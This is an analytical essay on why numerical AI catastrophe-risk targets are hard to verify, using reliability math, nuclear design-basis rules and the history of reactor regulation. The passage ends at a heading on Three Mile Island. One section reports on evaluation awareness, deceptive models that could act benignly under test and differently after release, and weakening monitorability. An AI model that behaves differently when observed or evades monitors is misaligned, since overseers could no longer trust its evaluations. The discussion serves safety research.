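# Replacing Unverifiable AI Risk Targets with Deterministic and Process Requirements

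## Risk targets and the requirements that can replace them

A risk target is a numerical limit on how likely a stated harm may be over a stated period or amount of use. Regulators of dangerous technologies have used such limits for decades. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan), a comparison of risk rules in four industries, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a figure of 10^-4 per reactor-year for core damage (damage to the fuel at the heart of a reactor) and 10^-6 per reactor-year for a large release of radioactivity. But the Commission applies its safety goals mainly to its own decisions about new rules. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two more examples. Under American aviation guidance from 1988, failures that would prevent an airliner's "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of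 no more than 10^-9 per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 10^-4 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 10^-6.

A limit of 10^-4 per reactor-year allows a reactor a one in 10,000 chance of core damage in any given year, including its first. A reactor that runs for 40 years exactly at the limit has about a 0.4% chance of core damage over its life, and a fleet of 400 such reactors would have one core damage accident every 25 years on average.

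The units of a risk target matter as much as the exponent. The airliner figure is per hour of flight, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts to one event in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane. The type of harm matters too. For nuclear plants, the American figure of 10^-4 per year is for core damage, which happens inside a plant and may hurt nobody outside it, whereas the British figure of 10^-4 per year is for a death. The two figures therefore do not express the same degree of caution.

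### How engineers estimate a small number

Nobody can watch a reactor for 10,000 years to see whether it meets its target, so engineers calculate the risk instead. Their main tool is probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates total risk by listing accident sequences and giving each a frequency and a consequence. Suppose a tank of pressurized ammonia stands near a town. Its cooling fails once in ten years, its relief valve sticks shut one time in 100, and the operator misses the rising pressure one time in ten. Multiplying the three gives a one in 10,000 chance per year that the tank bursts this way. The analyst does the same for corrosion, a collision with a truck and every other route on the list, adds up the frequencies, and estimates how many people each kind of burst would kill. Analysts diagram these sequences with event trees, which run forward from the cooling failure through each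 later success or failure, and fault trees, which run backward from the stuck valve to the combinations of faults behind it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of both to the Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The total is right only if the list is complete, and simple multiplication like this also assumes that the valve and the operator do not fail for the same reason.

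### Three kinds of rule for one tank

A regulator who wants to keep the townspeople safe could set a risk target requiring the tank's chance of bursting to stay below 10^-6 per year. Verifying this target means showing an outside party, at a stated level of confidence, that the tank meets it. No instrument can measure this probability directly, so the outside party has to find the whole assessment convincing, including its list of accident routes and the frequency assigned to each.

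The regulator could instead write a deterministic requirement, which is a pass-or-fail rule about what a system must withstand or contain, with no probability in the test. For example, the tank must hold one and a half times its highest working pressure for an hour, with the relief valve shut, without leaking. An inspector with a pump and a pressure gauge can check this in an afternoon. The result covers only that test, so a tank that passes may still burst years later from corrosion, which the rule doesn't cover.

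Or the regulator could write a process requirement, a rule about how a system is designed, checked or managed rather than how it performs. For example, it could require that a certified welder make every seam, a second person X-ray it, and the owner review all pressure alarms each month. The inspector would then read certificates and logs. A badly designed tank can still have perfect paperwork, but X-raying every seam will catch faults that no single pressure test would reveal.

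Substitution, as the word is used here, is the replacement of a risk target by deterministic or process requirements as the thing a developer must satisfy. Older industries have produced several well-developed versions of it:

- Design-basis rules give a plant a fixed list of accidents, and its designers must show that it survives each one under pessimistic assumptions.
- Defense in depth is the use of several successive protections, so that the failure of one does not cause the harm.
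- ALARP, British shorthand for "as low as reasonably practicable", obliges an operator to go on reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.
- Development assurance, which governs the software in airliners, prescribes design and checking activities that grow stricter with the severity of the failure they guard against.
- Management-based regulation makes a firm write, follow and review its own risk plan.

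Design-basis rules are deterministic, and defense in depth mostly is too. Development assurance and management-based regulation are process requirements. ALARP doesn't fit either category well, because it depends on a judgment about cost that often requires some estimate of the risk.

### AI law at the end of 2026

The AI catastrophes at issue include attacks with biological weapons built with a model's help, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the loss of human control over AI systems. No AI law in force at the end of 2026 appears to set a numerical limit on the chance of any of them.

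The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. The threshold measures training compute, which Koessler and colleagues consider a very imperfect proxy for risk, though useful as a first filter. Jackson and colleagues found that both the AI Act and California's law, SB 53, leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined. The EU's accompanying Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modeling, but there is no agreement on what that is. The state laws of California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

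Three bills before the US Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a program to evaluate advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also add government-set safety standards and let officials require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". This account describes all three bills as combinations of licenses, tests and standards, and mentions no maximum probability of disaster.

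### Who has proposed a number

Several people have argued for a numerical limit on AI risk. Campos and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management group SaferAI, want regulators to set a limit on probability multiplied by severity, as other industries do. Until severity is easier to quantify, they would accept a numerical probability attached to a scenario described in words. Their example is a 10% limit on the chance that, in any one year, a large language model (the kind of system behind today's chatbots) helps someone damage critical infrastructure. They use the 10% figure to illustrate the form of a limit rather than as a considered recommendation.

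Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, testified on December 2, 2025, for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the extinction risk humanity would accept as reasonable is closer to one in 100 million per year. He said the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reproduces the exchange. In a later interview with NDTV, Russell urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

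The two figures differ by a factor of ten million, though much of that gap reflects the difference between damaged infrastructure and human extinction. The gap between Russell's limit and current estimates of extinction risk is more awkward. Russell said that leading researchers and company heads put the risk at around 25%, which even spread over a century is about 250,000 times his proposed limit. Experts also disagree with one another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses that range from zero (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). The paper approaches the limit differently, through the probability of catastrophe that a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for the faster economic growth AI might bring. That probability depends on how one values growth against survival, so it would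 not be an engineering finding.

A risk target has to specify both how bad an outcome is and how likely it is allowed to be, but some numbers that look like risk targets specify only how bad it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that the AI company xAI has set its threshold for misuse at over 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, caused by cyberterrorism or weapons of mass destruction. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a draft bill from the AI developer Anthropic would have the government block models only if they threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill's word "threaten", in its ordinary meaning, might cover both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance of such harm.

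### What developers use instead

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they commit to added safeguards. These thresholds stand in for levels of risk. For instance, a company might commit to adding stronger filters and tighter security against theft before releasing any model that can give a novice real help toward a biological weapon. Staff then run tests, known as model evaluations, to see whether a new model has reached that level. The commitment applies once the model reaches the threshold and does not specify a probability.

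Koessler and colleagues explain that a model's abilities are easier to measure than its risk. But risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared, and testing the model measures none of these. A company that sets one threshold for biology and another for hacking may therefore be accepting quite different levels of danger in the two fields without knowing it. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that a capability threshold can implicitly encode a tolerance for risk. The developer has still chosen a level of risk, but outsiders cannot challenge that choice because the developer has not written it down.

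When Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wrote in June 2024, this arrangement was new, and only three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published such policies. A month earlier, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies had promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. The researchers advised companies to define risk targets (which they called "risk thresholds"), use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for anything stricter, and expected risk targets to play a larger part if the estimates improved.

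Companies then took the last step without the first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the developers' published policies, and almost all scored below 10% on setting a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%, for describing the outcomes it means to prevent in each area. OpenAI scored 16% and xAI 13%. No developer stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability. At least one policy set no criterion for acceptable risk from misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend), on the ground that its thresholds in that area were only exploratory.

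Researchers have not closed the gap either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, surveyed in autumn 2024, on how thresholds should work. They generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold and governments should be able to enforce it, but also that reliable methods for estimating AI risk are lacking. Anyone who holds both views will find it hard to support a binding risk target today, even if it seems desirable in principle. In 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still described developers' safety practices as often out of line with established risk management. Jackson and colleagues concluded that methods from reactor and aerospace engineering are of limited use for AI without significant adaptation, because they assume that failures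 can be specified in advance.

AI is an odd case of substitution because its governance largely began with the substitutes. In the older industries that Behrens and Özcan compare, government agencies commonly define an acceptable level of risk, and companies must show that their products are suitably safe. In AI, companies wrote their own capability thresholds and safety plans, and legislators then began to require such plans. No regulator ever enforced a numerical limit, so there is no earlier number for judging whether today's thresholds and plans are strict enough. The choice for AI is between requirements that people can check now and a target that nobody has yet adopted. This leaves open what a society would gain by settling for those requirements, and what it would lose by never stating how much risk is too much.

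## When a risk target cannot be verified

People who want to abandon a numerical limit for AI risk usually argue that nobody could show whether a system meets it. This argument is easy to confuse with the separate claims that the risk is too high or that it is unknown.

A risk can be too high, unknown, or probably low enough but impossible to verify. Suppose the target for an ammonia tank is a one in 10,000 chance of bursting per year. If tanks of this design have burst about once in every 500 years of service, the risk is too high, and the owner should repair or drain the tank. If the tank is made of a new alloy whose corrosion nobody has studied, the risk is unknown and could be far above or below the target. If the design is familiar and has 200 years of combined service without a burst, engineers might reasonably put the risk at one in 50,000 per year, which comfortably meets the target.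 But the service record alone rules out only risks above about one in 67 per year, so an inspector who doubts the engineers' reasoning cannot use it to confirm that the tank meets the target.

Failing to verify a risk target is not evidence of danger. The consequences depend on who carries the burden of proof. An unverifiable target amounts to a ban if the developer must show that the risk is below the limit, but it permits almost anything if the regulator must show that the risk is above it.

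### What a clean record can prove

The figure of one in 67 is a 95% upper bound on the chance of failure. Suppose a system goes through n independent trials without failing, and each trial has the same unknown chance p of failure. The chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. The tank's 200 years without failure give a bound of 3/200, or 1.5%. A single failure during the trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

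The rule also gives the amount of failure-free operation needed to verify a target, which is three divided by the target. A limit of one in 10,000 per year needs 30,000 failure-free tank-years, which a large industry might collect. For flight software, the testing time is impractical. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1991), considered a target of a 10^-9 chance of failure in a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Software that just meets this target runs for about 10^10 hours, on average, before failing. With ten copies on test at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114,155 years, which Rushby (2009) cites as 114,000 years in *Software Verification and System Assurance*. Even 10,000 copies would need 114 years. Establishing the target at 95% confidence would take the ten copies about three times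 as long as the expected wait, with no failures.

The aviation target is sensible, but testing cannot come close to confirming it. Rushby reconstructs the target from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10^7 hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and the fleet should expect none of them in its lifetime, each failure can be allowed a rate of about 10^-9 per hour. Rushby puts the practical limit of testing at a failure probability of about 10^-4, and only when test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use.

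Systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. In another version of their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 16 days. Flight control software handles ten inputs a second or more, so the exception did not help NASA.

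Engineers have looked for shortcuts, such as finding and fixing faults until the failure rate is low enough. But the most troublesome faults show up first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time.

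Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. Butler and Finelli considered a case where each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of system failure is about 10^-8 per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. Showing by experiment that the versions are independent enough takes as much testing as verifying the original target would.

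Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much a failure-free test should change the opinion of someone who already has one about the system. Bayesian statistics represents that opinion as a prior, a probability held before seeing the test results, and then updates it. An observer with no useful prior belief who sees t hours without failure can justify only a 50:50 chance of another t hours without failure. Suppose the requirement is even odds of surviving a million hours, and the system runs for 1,000 hours without failure. In their examples, an observer who accepts the system after this test must have believed beforehand that it had a 46% to 50% chance of surviving a million hours, so the test added almost nothing to the observer's confidence.

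### The chance that the argument is wrong

When testing runs out, engineers calculate, and the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out what this does to a very small estimate. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe either happens with the argument sound or happens with it unsound, so P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). By the definition of conditional probability, each joint probability is a product, which gives

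P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but the reasoning has a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning is flawed, so cutting the reported figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

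Assuming that only one argument in 1,000 is flawed is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Their best example is an influential analysis done before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up. It put the risk of the collider creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth at less than 2 × 10^-9 per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance that it contained a mistake, which is over a million times the estimated risk.

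The analysis was flawed because it relied on the survival of planets and stars under bombardment by cosmic rays, and observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their repaired argument gave an even lower risk, below 10^-12 per year, so the flaw was harmless, but the physicists who used the original report had no way of knowing that.

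An estimate of one in a billion can be too high by only a tiny amount but too low by a great deal, which is how Ord and colleagues answer the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well mean a lower risk. A more serious weakness, which they admit, is that nobody has a good way to estimate P(X|not A), the danger that remains if an argument fails. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on the risk, P(X|not A) × P(not A), rather than a better estimate. Anyone who claims a risk below that bound needs a further argument for it. The bound hardly matters for large estimates. If a sound-looking argument puts the risk at 10%, a one in 1,000 chance of error leaves it at about 10%.

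### Whose probability?

An AI regulator would face a more basic problem, because experts do not agree even roughly on the risk. The guesses mentioned earlier range from zero to almost 100%. Analysts can disagree widely even about a chemical plant, whose valves and pipes have decades of failure records, and AI catastrophe has no such records.

Averaging expert estimates doesn't settle whether a system meets a risk limit, because the result can depend on the averaging method. If one expert estimates the risk at 0.001% and another at 50%, the ordinary average is about 25%, while the geometric mean, which suits quantities that differ by factors of ten, is about 0.2%. Against a limit of 1%, the system fails by the ordinary average and passes by the geometric mean.

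*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the AI debate with the engineers' warnings before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, and argues that regulators must work with contested, partly subjective probabilities whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. This is right about decisions, since a minister who must decide this week whether to license a system should use the best guesses available. But verifying a target means convincing an outside party who may not share the developer's guesses, and expert opinion is too scattered to convince them.

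Developers' own risk assessments show the difficulty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it calls severe and pervasive hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment "low". These judgments may be fair, but an outsider could not tell from them whether "very unlikely" meets a limit of 0.03%.

### Why AI is harder to test than an airliner

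The 3/n rule assumes that trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. AI strains both assumptions.

Attackers are part of the reason a risk target cannot be verified. Bad weather reaches a flight computer at random, but a person who wants weapons advice from a chatbot searches for a request that works. Suppose a model refuses all but one in a million phrasings of a dangerous question. Random testing would give it an excellent score, but once somebody finds the phrasing that works and posts it online, every attacker can use it. Current models are less robust than that. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request switched leading models between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

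Models also change too fast for anyone to build up a record. Littlewood and Strigini observed that engineers can transfer confidence from an old product to a new one only if the two are very similar, and that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. A new AI model may differ from the last in training data, size and the tools it can use, and people may use it in ways that did not exist a year before. One limitation Anthropic lists for its risk assessment is that capabilities and dangerous tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

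One difficulty is that models can tell when someone is testing them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers it a key problem for alignment evaluations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on the institute's recent tests. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings from 凤凰网科技, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test.

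A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring whether behavior changes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's published assessment of the model, in which investigators examined the model's internal workings during simulated conversations. In 43% of the conversations, they linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Anthropic models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behavior. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might just point out that the scenario looks artificial.

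Even so, the finding weakens the statistical evidence from testing. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, a thousand clean tests show only how it behaves when it believes it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look benign to its testers and act differently after release. Running more tests of the same kind would not reduce this error.

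An alternative is to monitor models after release, but a record with no incidents shows that none occurred only if someone would have noticed one. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's findings, that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

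### A ceiling that halves every year

Suppose a government decides that the total chance of an AI catastrophe, over all future years, should stay at or below 1%. A constant annual limit can't achieve this, since even 0.5% a year gives about a 39% chance over a century. The limit has to fall over time, and the simplest way is to start at 0.5% and halve it every year, because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... adds up to 1. The 3/n rule then gives the number of catastrophe-free system-years needed to confirm each year's limit at 95% confidence, where a system-year is one AI system in use for one year.

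| Year | Ceiling for that year | Event-free, comparable system-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 600 |
| 5 | about 0.031% | about 9,600 |
| 10 | about 0.001% | about 307,000 |

If ten developers each ran ten comparable systems, they would accumulate 100 system-years annually. At that rate, confirming the ceiling for year 1 would take six years, the ceiling for year 5 would take 96 years, and the ceiling for year 10 would take about 3,000 years. The same systems or close equivalents would have to run the whole time, but developers replace their models within months.

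A popular chatbot may hold millions of conversations at once, but its copies can fairly be counted as separate trials only for small, unrelated mistakes. They share the same trained parameters and operate in the same world, so a new situation could expose a hidden flaw in all of them together. A million copies that have never met the situation provide no more evidence about it than one copy does. If the ceiling covers the whole world's AI, as the government's 1% does, the relevant unit is a year of world history, so each year adds only one observation. For human extinction, even a long clean record would be suspect because people can only observe a history in which humanity has survived, as Tegmark and Bostrom argued about colliders.

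A record can refute a strict ceiling much faster than it can confirm one. If the risk were at the year-10 ceiling, the chance of any catastrophe in ten system-years would be about one in 10,000. A single catastrophe in that time would therefore be strong evidence that the risk was above the ceiling, but the evidence would come too late to prevent that catastrophe.

### Ways around the problem

Bayesian methods reduce the amount of experience needed, though not by much. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer without prior beliefs, the chance of an event in the next year after t clean years is 1/(t + 1). Getting that down to the year-10 ceiling takes about 102,000 system-years, a third of the earlier total. Anything shorter has to draw on prior evidence, such as the developer's track record. They considered that too. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and one starts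 with no view of its reliability, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten good models in a row would leave a one in 12 chance that the next one misses the target. Even this assumes that somebody knows the first ten met it, which is exactly what nobody can establish. (Rushby discusses another route, assigning a probability that a program has no faults at all, which suits small and simple programs best.)

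A Bayesian regulator can still make coherent decisions, but with so little data, the conclusions depend mostly on the prior. If one person's initial estimate of the risk is near zero and another's is near certainty, they will still disagree widely after seeing the same ten years without an incident.

Levy and Perl propose certifying only that an AI's failure rate is acceptable over a defined range of inputs, such as photographs of pedestrians with varying amounts of glare. A public authority first sets the acceptable rate and the range. Testers then make many slightly altered versions of each input and record how close the AI comes to a wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the testers can estimate from its shape how often the AI would err. The method needs no access to the model's internal workings and gives a regulator a definite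 pass or fail. On small networks where an exact count was possible, the estimates came within 1% of the true values.

The method is better suited to moderate failure rates than to tiny ones. When researchers tested language models on text with random typing errors, the scores often failed to follow a bell curve, which voids the formal guarantee. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% against a true 94.61% in one case, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is far larger than a target of 10^-9. Levy and Perl use a target of 10^-9 per hour in their example of an automatic braking system, which they present as a proof of concept. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, to bound the sampling error. Keeping that bound no larger than the target at 99% confidence requires more than 2 × 10^18 sampled images.

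The certificate does not cover deliberate attackers or inputs outside the chosen range, and it lapses when the developer makes a material change to the system. Within those limits it could be valuable, because three million representative trials without a failure would show at 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than one in a million dangerous requests of the kind tested. The chance of a biological attack would still depend on the attackers and on society's other defenses.

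Risk models are meant to supply those missing links. Jackson and colleagues describe one approach, in which modelers break a cyberattack into steps and ask experts how much AI raises the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage they do. A computer then combines the answers thousands of times to produce a range for annual losses. Even a rough model of this kind can show which step in an attack is hardest, and therefore where a safeguard would help most.

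The models are still far from able to verify a strict target. Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which model structure suits which risk. A model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be correlated, yet most current models treat all the quantities as independent, usually without justification. Historical data could help check the models, but damage reports vary widely between sources. As ordinary criminals adopt AI, it is also getting harder for researchers to establish what attacks look like without it.

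Ord and colleagues suggest that modelers check their predictions against smaller and more common disasters, have other teams repeat the calculation, and appoint devil's advocates to attack it. Several independent arguments for the same conclusion help most, because the conclusion would lose its support only if all of them failed. Suppose this work reduced the chance of a serious flaw in an AI risk model to 1%, and that a flawed model would leave a 10% chance of catastrophe that year. The floor would then be 0.1%. Such a model might be enough to show compliance for the first three years, while the government's ceiling falls from 0.5% to 0.125%. In the fourth year the ceiling drops to about 0.06%, which is below the floor, so even a risk estimate of zero from the model could not show that the system complied.

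## Design-basis rules: surviving a fixed list of accidents

American officials faced an unverifiable risk target before the country had any commercial reactors. In 1950, government advisers feared that the Hanford reactors, which made plutonium for weapons, might run out of control and explode. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that proof that the chance was only one in a million would have reassured them. General Electric, which ran the site, tried to estimate the probability but had too little operating experience and computing power.

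The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power until the mid-1970s, did no better. A 1957 study for the AEC found that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. When it updated the study in the mid-1960s, a contractor working from limited operating data could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years. A second estimate, based partly on judgment, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The contractor's upper bound was 200,000 times the highest value in that range. The AEC's staff decided that the estimates were useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

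The AEC regulated reactors by asking whether a plant would protect the public if a severe accident happened. Engineers picked a hypothetical accident and bounded it, meaning they analyzed it under assumptions so pessimistic that any real accident of that type should be milder. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) explains that the AEC took this approach because nobody could yet calculate accident probabilities. The AEC never stated how much risk remained once a plant had passed.

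The accidents a plant had to survive in this way were called its design-basis accidents. Other industries use the same idea. An airliner's manufacturer, for example, must show that the plane can still climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff, however rarely that happens.

### One pipe break, step by step

The classic design-basis accident is a break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. The analyst assumes that the pipe breaks completely and that water pours out of both broken ends. Pressure collapses and the remaining water flashes into steam. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with about 6% of the reactor's full power, which is enough to melt the core unless new water arrives.

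Next, the analyst assumes that the outside electricity supply fails, so the emergency pumps depend on the plant's own diesel generators. Under the single-failure rule, the analyst must also assume that one piece of emergency equipment fails, and must choose the piece whose loss does the most harm. If the plant has two generators and each powers one set of pumps, the worst failure might be a generator that does not start. The other set must then cool the core alone, so in practice designers install at least two of everything important. Wellock reports that the AEC's 1965 draft design criteria applied the single-failure rule only to reactor protection systems and control rods. The 1967 draft extended it to electric power and to the cooling of the core and the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor.

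The starting conditions are pessimistic too. Under the traditional method, the analyst assumes that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that its fuel gives off 20% more decay heat than a 1971 industry standard predicts.

A computer program then calculates how hot the cladding gets. Cladding is the thin metal tube around the fuel pellets. The result must satisfy five criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, usually cited as 10 CFR 50.46:

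- The cladding never gets hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).
- Oxidation consumes no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The reaction between cladding and steam produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the metal around the fuel reacted.
- The core keeps a shape that water can still cool.
- The emergency system can go on removing heat for as long as the fuel requires it.

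A calculated peak of 2,150°F passes the first test and 2,250°F fails it, no matter how rarely large pipes break. The analyst repeats the calculation for breaks of other sizes and locations, because the largest break is not always the worst.

Regulators developed the temperature and oxidation limits as surrogates for keeping the core in a coolable shape, according to the *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* (2026). Very hot cladding reacts with steam, which makes the metal brittle and releases hydrogen and more heat. Regulators could use these surrogates because laboratories had heated samples of cladding in steam and recorded when they became brittle.

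Inspectors verify a calculation, because nobody breaks the main pipe of a working power plant to check the result. This is weaker evidence than the pressure test on the ammonia tank. In 1970 and 1971, small-scale experiments in Idaho suggested that steam pressure could slow the cooling of the core and that much of the emergency water might run out of the broken pipe. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and Congress, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC’s PRA Policy Statement* (2006). The results became public anyway, and after long public hearings the AEC issued formal cooling criteria in 1974.

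Under today's rule, a plant owner who finds an error or makes a change that shifts the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for redoing the analysis or otherwise showing compliance. Since 1988, owners have been able to use realistic models instead of the pessimistic ones if they account for the uncertainty and show a "high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits. This probability concerns errors in the calculation, not how often pipes break.

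### The probability behind the list

Choosing which accidents go on the list still depends on probability. Nourbakhsh's *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* acknowledges that regulators considered likelihood when choosing the accidents but did not quantify it. An accident had to be "credible", which officials have interpreted as having a frequency above one in a million per year. The AEC left the most severe class of accidents out of its environmental reviews because it judged their probability to be about one in 100 million, a figure that nobody could verify either.

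The single-failure rule also depends on a judgment about probability. Suppose each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. Under the rule, the designer plans for one pump failing but not both, which is reasonable only if a double failure is that rare.

A dispute that began in 1969 shows how much can depend on such judgments. A typical plant had a routine upset, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, about once a year, and the reactor was supposed to shut itself down in response. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 attempts, partly because a single defect could disable all its redundant parts, as had happened to the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have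 about one failed shutdown a year. General Electric put the odds of failure at less than one in 400 trillion, and all four American reactor manufacturers argued that the accident was not credible and did not belong on the list.

The AEC's staff responded with an informal limit of 10^-7 per year for any single type of accident. Confirming that limit from experience would take 30 million failure-free reactor-years under the 3/n rule. The argument lasted 15 years, and regulators eventually adopted a separate regulation for failed shutdowns.

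Design-basis rules therefore move the unverifiable number from the end of the safety argument to the beginning. This lets regulators settle the list once, in public, so inspectors don't have to reopen it for each plant. But an accident left off the list gets no analysis, and a plant can satisfy every rule even if the judgment that excluded it was wrong by a factor of 1,000.

The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), now wants to choose the list more openly. A 2025 executive order told it to concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". Its 553-page proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (covered in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel, 2026), would formally define "design basis events" and "beyond design basis events". Draft guidance would sort accidents into these categories mainly by how often the initiating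 event, such as a pipe break, occurs. Plants that adopt the definitions could stop analyzing some events that turn out not to be credible. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor regulation completed under the order.

Explicit frequency cutoffs would be easier to challenge than the word "credible". Operators could easily apply them to common events by counting them. But American reactors have accumulated only several thousand reactor-years of operation, enough to confirm frequencies down to roughly one in 1,000 per year. Applying a much lower cutoff would still require calculation and judgment.

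### Three Mile Island: a small leak

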